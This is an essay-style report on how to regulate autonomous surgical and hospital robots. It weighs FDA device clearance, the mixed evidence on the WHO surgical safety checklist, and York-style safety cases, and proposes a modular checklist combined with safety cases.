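The United States has also long separated the regulation of devices from the regulation of medicine. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a device for a stated use, while doctors generally choose the treatment for a particular patient. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* argues that the agency should assess only whether a surgical platform is safe and effective for performing surgery, with perhaps 30 days of follow-up, and leave long-term outcomes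 to the medical profession.

That division is easier to defend when a surgeon steers the robot. If the robot chooses which tissue to remove, its judgement is part of the product. A cancer operation can go smoothly but leave tumour behind, and this may not become apparent within 30 days. Medical training and licensing now cover such decisions when surgeons make them, but it is not settled who should assess a robot's decisions.

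### Approval one device at a time

Regulators usually assess a particular product for a particular use. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing "substantial equivalence" to an earlier device. FDAnews reports that the da Vinci robot obtained clearance this way, by comparison with instruments for keyhole surgery. The reviewer mainly asks how the new device differs from the earlier one and whether the differences raise new safety questions. The answers depend on the two devices being compared, so they don't readily become checklist items for all robots.

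Clearance for general use also depends on the surgeon. According to FDAnews, the FDA generally considers a new, specific procedure to fall within a device's cleared general use, though it expects additional supporting data. This is reasonable for a teleoperated robot because a trained surgeon knows how to perform each operation. Training a controller only to clip ducts and arteries does not prepare it for hernia repair, so each new procedure for such a robot is closer to a new device.

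When a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predecessor, the FDA can create a new category with its own "special controls", such as particular tests or labels. These controls are legally binding checklists, but each set applies to a narrow type of device. The FDA also tends to define these categories for devices that a person controls. One FDA classification record describes robotic arms and keyhole instruments "that are controlled by a qualified surgeon", so an autonomous version would not fit the description.

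The range of devices that might count as surgical robots is also changing. In a white paper on digital surgery, SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, discusses powered staplers that sense how far they have compressed the tissue and traditional instruments that now contain robotic parts. Anyone writing a checklist for surgical robots would have to decide whether it covers these devices.

When devices are assessed individually, a reviewer can demand evidence that suits the machine, such as a test with blood on the lens for a robot that depends on its camera. The drawback is that much of what reviewers and manufacturers learn stays in confidential files. If one company discovers during a review that its robot can mistake a carer's arm for the patient's, the next company may have to discover the same problem for itself.

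## Existing checklists, their record, and safety cases as an alternative

Companies could share such discoveries through a common checklist. The best evidence on whether this would make patients safer comes from a checklist unrelated to robots.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) promotes a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, who go through it aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, they introduce themselves by name and role, discuss what might go wrong, and confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, they count the needles and sponges.

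*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the list in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The study compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the list with 3,955 from afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11% to 7%.

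The researchers also tracked six of the safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. But complication rates at individual hospitals did not simply fall as teams completed more steps. In one hospital, staff already took all six steps for 94% of patients, and the checklist hardly changed that figure, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which the researchers could not measure, may have contributed, as may chance and the staff's knowledge that they were in a study.

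### The Ontario study

Ontario began publishing data on hospitals' use of surgical checklists in 2010, and almost all its hospitals adopted one around then. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this as a natural experiment. For each of 101 hospitals, it compared a three-month period before the checklist was introduced with a three-month period that began three months after.

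| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Evidence that teams used the list | Researchers tracked six safety steps | Hospitals reported their own use |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the WHO checklist, objected in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the study was too small to detect the 9% fall in deaths that it measured. About a fifth of the operations, for example, were eye operations, which hardly anyone dies from. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that more than 200,000 operations were plenty to detect the large effect that earlier studies had found.

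Both are right, because they concern effects of different sizes. The Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This rules out a halving of deaths, but not a smaller benefit that would still matter. If the measured fall was real and due to the checklist, it saved about 64 lives in three months.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Gawande cites British hospitals that also reported almost universal adoption, where observers found that teams followed the critical steps in only 9% of cases. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, made the same argument in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* He wrote that "it is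 not the act of ticking off a checklist that reduces complications", but doing what the list calls for.

It is hard to test this by comparing patients whose teams completed the checklist with those whose teams did not. In one Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, and did not fall among the rest. But teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, so the emergency may explain the difference rather than the skipped checklist.

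Training is another possible explanation. In PSNet's interview *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), Leape said that the real point of the checklist is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. Gawande cites a programme in 74 US veterans' hospitals that combined the checklist with a day of team training and cut deaths by 18% compared with other hospitals. Ontario did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special programme or teaching when they introduced the list. But if this explanation is right, much of the credit belongs to the training, and a hospital might get the same benefit with a different list, or perhaps with none.

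Urbach and colleagues replied to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) that the early studies had probably exaggerated the benefit, since halving deaths would exceed the combined effect of all the steps on the list. Many of those steps, such as monitoring oxygen, had been normal practice in North America for decades. The eight-hospital study offers some support for this. In its four high-income hospitals, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily have been chance, whereas in the other four they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

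Later research has not settled how much the surgical safety checklist helps. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 25 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and found that adverse events after surgery did not improve consistently. Another review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), noted that researchers had written little about how teams go through the list. The checklist probably helps where teams use it properly, and helps most where they were often missing basic steps, so a hospital with good habits should not expect it to halve deaths.

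### Where checklists help

The surgical checklist has several advantages that a list for autonomous robots would lack. Every operation includes an anaesthetic or something similar, a first cut and the patient's departure, which provide natural points to stop and check. Surgeons have long known that people operate on the wrong side or leave sponges behind. Someone in the room can tell whether each item on the list is true, usually within seconds. One such item is whether the patient has received antibiotics, and the share of patients who received them correctly rose from 56% to 83% in the eight hospitals.

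Even then, a checklist works only if people are willing and able to use it. In *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a thesis on healthcare chatbots, Aftab (2025) warns that hospitals adopting checklists from aviation also need the training, teamwork and changes in culture that came with them.

The WHO checklist does not mention robots. The team discusses equipment before the first cut and reports any problems with it at the end. A hospital could add items for a robot, but the team could check only some of them.

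| Possible item | Can the team check it before the operation? |
|---|---|
| The position marker on the patient's leg is tight | Yes, by hand |
| The emergency stop is within reach | Yes, by looking |
| The robot is running the version that the hospital tested | Yes, if the robot displays the version and keeps no other memory |
| The surgeon can take over quickly enough | Only by rehearsing it |
| The controller will recognise this patient's cystic duct | No |

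The last item is the most important for a robot that clips and cuts the duct. A nurse could read it aloud and the surgeon could answer "yes", but the surgeon would be guessing. That answer may do harm if the team then watches the robot less closely.

If the surgeon had to take over from the robot, the question about equipment at the end of the operation could prompt the team to record why while everyone who saw it is still in the room.

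### Lists that cover robots or medical AI

*A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) is for researchers who test robots in places such as museums, shopping centres and stations. The team had a combined 42 years of experience with such work and noticed that research groups kept repeating one another's mistakes, partly because journals seldom publish accounts of what went wrong.

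They first listed the steps they had taken in their own projects, or wished they had. The combined list soon became too long to use, so they sorted it into a table with three rows (before, during and after the trial) and three columns (the robot, the people and the public place), and put the details on cards. Each of the 48 cards has a topic such as "Site Visits" on the front and specific items on the back, such as trying the Wi-Fi in several places.

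The researchers then showed the checklist to six experts in hour-long interviews. Most of the resulting changes were additions. One expert, whose study tracked people's eye movements, added an item about synchronising the data from different sensors. Another disagreed with the order of the cards, which implied that researchers choose a robot before visiting the site. This expert always visited the site first and chose a robot to suit it. Liang and colleagues stopped presenting the cards within each part of the table as a fixed sequence.

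All six experts thought the checklist could be useful, but their opinions don't show whether it works. One member of the team used it for a trial in a university building. It helped her anticipate the building managers' questions and prepare troubleshooting guides for the people handling the robot. It did not prevent a motor from overheating when more people turned up than expected and the robot had to move more than in earlier tests. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no preparation covers every situation. Their remedy is to add each surprise to the checklist so that the next team can prepare for it.

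The list was not meant for patients, and a hospital would need to add much to it. Its topics include consent, data protection, accessibility and safe movement, but not infection control, medical records or what happens to a patient's treatment when the robot stops. Unlike a museum visitor, a patient may be unable to walk away from a robot because they are sedated, attached to a drip or unable to stand.

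German notified bodies, which assess medical devices before sale, drew up a questionnaire for devices that use AI, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, adopted it in 2024. Manufacturers answer questions about their data, how they developed the model and how they plan to monitor it after sale. The answers can reveal gaps in the file before the assessment begins. But even if a manufacturer fully and honestly describes training data from only three hospitals, the assessor still has to decide whether three are enough.

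### How a safety case works

In a safety case, developers start from the robot and its use instead of a list of items. They state a claim, such as "this robot is acceptably safe for this task on this ward", and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also give an argument for why the evidence supports the small claims and why those together support the large one. Reviewers need this argument to tell whether the test reports are the right ones.

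Many developers draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a system from the University of York. Aftab describes its main parts: goals are the claims, strategies show how a claim breaks down into smaller claims, context states the conditions under which a claim holds, and solutions are the evidence. A hollow diamond under a claim shows reviewers that the argument for it is unfinished.

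*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes York's methods for building safety cases. One of them, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in eight phases. Developers first define where the robot will work, because the same humanoid robot would pose different hazards in a factory and a retirement home. They then identify dangerous scenarios, decide how the robot should stay safe in them and derive requirements for its design. They also have to plan for failures and for what the robot does if it ends up somewhere it was not designed for. The last phase is verification and validation.

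A companion method, AMLAS, covers the robot's machine-learned components. Developers specify what each one does and how well it must perform, then show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that purpose.

Two further methods distinguish errors caused by wrong or missing information about the robot's surroundings from bad decisions it would make even with perfect information. Better data would solve the problem if the ward robot had no record of a stroke patient's swallowing restriction, but not if it had the record and still gave in to an insistent visitor.

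### A short example: drinks on a stroke ward

Suppose a hospital wants that robot to bring drinks to patients on one stroke ward during the day. The full safety case would cover collisions, spills and much else. This part uses invented evidence and deals only with the claim that the robot never gives a patient a drink that their swallowing restriction forbids.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
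|---|---|---|
| The medical record contains the patient's current restriction | Therapists compare 300 records with their own assessments and find no errors | How long does a new restriction take to reach the record? |
| The robot checks the record before every delivery and refuses if it cannot | Engineers prove this for a model of the software and see no failures in 300 test deliveries, some with the connection cut | Could the robot be reading an old copy? |
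| The robot gives the drink to the right person | The robot scans wristbands in 300 deliveries to volunteers, some of whom have swapped beds, and makes no mistakes | What if a patient passes the drink to a neighbour? |
| The cup contains what its label says | None yet | Who thickens the drinks, and who checks them? |

The table leaves out the language-model planner because ordinary code compares the drink with the record and blocks the delivery if they conflict, whatever the planner decides. The hospital could therefore replace the planner without repeating this part of the case, as long as the new one could not bypass the block. The hospital would still have to repeat other parts, such as the tests of whether the robot ignores an alarm.

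The safety case also shows who has to supply each piece of evidence. The manufacturer can test the software, but only the hospital can show that its records are up to date.

The evidence is too weak. As with the gallbladder trials, 300 checks without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 1%. Across the three claims with evidence, the combined rate could be up to about 3%. If the robot made 20 deliveries a day to patients with restrictions, the hospital could not rule out about four wrong drinks a week. The proof might justify a lower figure for the software, but not for the records or the wristbands.

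The hospital could collect far more evidence, or it could change the task so that the robot brings the drinks to a nurse, who hands them out as nurses do now. That would save less of the nurse's time, but the claim would be much easier to support. A good safety case often leads to a change like this because it reveals the weak point while the developers can still address it.

### The case for each

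Checklists are quick to introduce and require few resources. The eight hospitals each introduced the WHO list within a month, and only two of its measures, oxygen monitoring and antibiotics, need significant resources. Because everyone answers the same questions, hospitals or products are easy to compare and missing items are easy to notice. A small company with no safety engineer can learn a lot from a list that experienced people have written.

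But the easiest thing to compare is whether people ticked the boxes. Ontario published every hospital's compliance figures, and nearly all were close to 100%. If Leape and Gawande are right, those figures are weak evidence of what happened in the operating room. A manufacturer under pressure to launch a robot has at least as much reason as a busy surgical team to tick a box without doing the check.

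A safety case is tailored to the particular robot. The developers have to explain why their evidence is enough, which they cannot do by ticking a box, and a reviewer can challenge each step. In the drinks example, a reviewer who knows stroke wards would probably ask about thickened drinks straight away, while one who knows only software might spend a week on the proof and never ask. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on people who are scarce, expensive and not equally good at finding the same faults. Safety cases for two robots may also differ so much that a hospital cannot easily compare them.

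The more serious objection is that developers usually write the safety case after deciding that they want to sell the robot. By then they are looking for reasons why it is safe, and a long, orderly argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A safety case for the Therac-25 would have listed the one-in-100-billion figure from its fault tree as evidence that the software was safe, and a reviewer would have had to ask where the figure came from.

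Safety cases can also turn into box-ticking. York's methods include standard argument patterns that developers fill in with their own evidence. The patterns save time and make it harder to forget a step, but a team can fill one in as thoughtlessly as a form. A partial remedy is to have someone outside the project write the strongest argument that the robot is unsafe and require the developers to answer it.

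There is also much less evidence about what safety cases achieve than there is for checklists, whose record is mixed but includes death rates from hundreds of thousands of operations. Aftab tested a safety-case method on a chatbot in use in English hospitals, and interviews with the people involved suggested that it helped to identify failures and trace them to requirements. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fewer patients came to harm. There seems to be no study of safety cases comparable to the Ontario study of checklists.

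### A core list with modules

The two approaches can be combined. A committee could add modules for each kind of use to the shared core list and its supplements for each architecture. Developers would answer the relevant questions and use the answers as evidence in a safety case. Liang and colleagues already do something similar with their cards, as they expect researchers to look through every topic and choose the items that apply.

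For a robot that learned by imitation to clip and cut the cystic duct, the questions might include these:

| Part of the list | Example question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Core | What does the robot do if the power fails at each stage of the task, and how did you test this? | Manufacturer |
| Imitation learning | How often did the robot recover from deliberately disturbed starting positions, and what happened when it did not? | Manufacturer |
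| Keyhole surgery | How long does a surgeon need to take over when the artery is bleeding? | Manufacturer, from tests with surgeons |
| This hospital | Who on each shift can finish the operation without the robot? | Hospital |

These questions can't be answered yes or no, so they are harder to tick off without thinking. They also don't set a pass mark. A 95% recovery rate might be acceptable for a robot that fails by stopping in clear space, but not for one that fails by cutting the wrong tube. The developers would have to defend their figure in the safety case.

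The plan has two weaknesses. A robot that combines architectures needs several supplements, and its most dangerous fault may be in how the parts they cover interact. The core would therefore have to test the whole robot with faults injected between its components. Manufacturers might also avoid a demanding supplement by describing their robot as a different type, for instance by calling a learned controller an accessory to hand-written code, so someone independent should decide which supplements apply.

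Checklists also tend to grow too long, because each accident suggests a new question and nobody wants to be responsible for removing an old one. The Harvard School of Public Health's announcement of the results from the eight hospitals included the advice that such checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world. A list for designers can be longer than one for a surgical team, because designers have months rather than minutes to use it. But Liang and colleagues found their list unmanageable well before it covered a single patient. A maintainer could drop questions that have not changed a design in several years, except those about rare and catastrophic failures.

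Nobody has tested such a list, and it would be a mistake to make one compulsory just because it seems sensible. After the Ontario study, Urbach and colleagues argued that safety measures should be evaluated as rigorously as any other treatment, including in trials that randomise whole hospitals. A first trial for robots could be much cheaper. Researchers could plant 20 known faults in a robot's design and give it to 40 teams of engineers, only half of them with the list. If the teams with the list found more of the planted faults, the list would have shown some value. The researchers should also count the other faults each group found, in case the teams with the list stopped looking once they reached the end of it.
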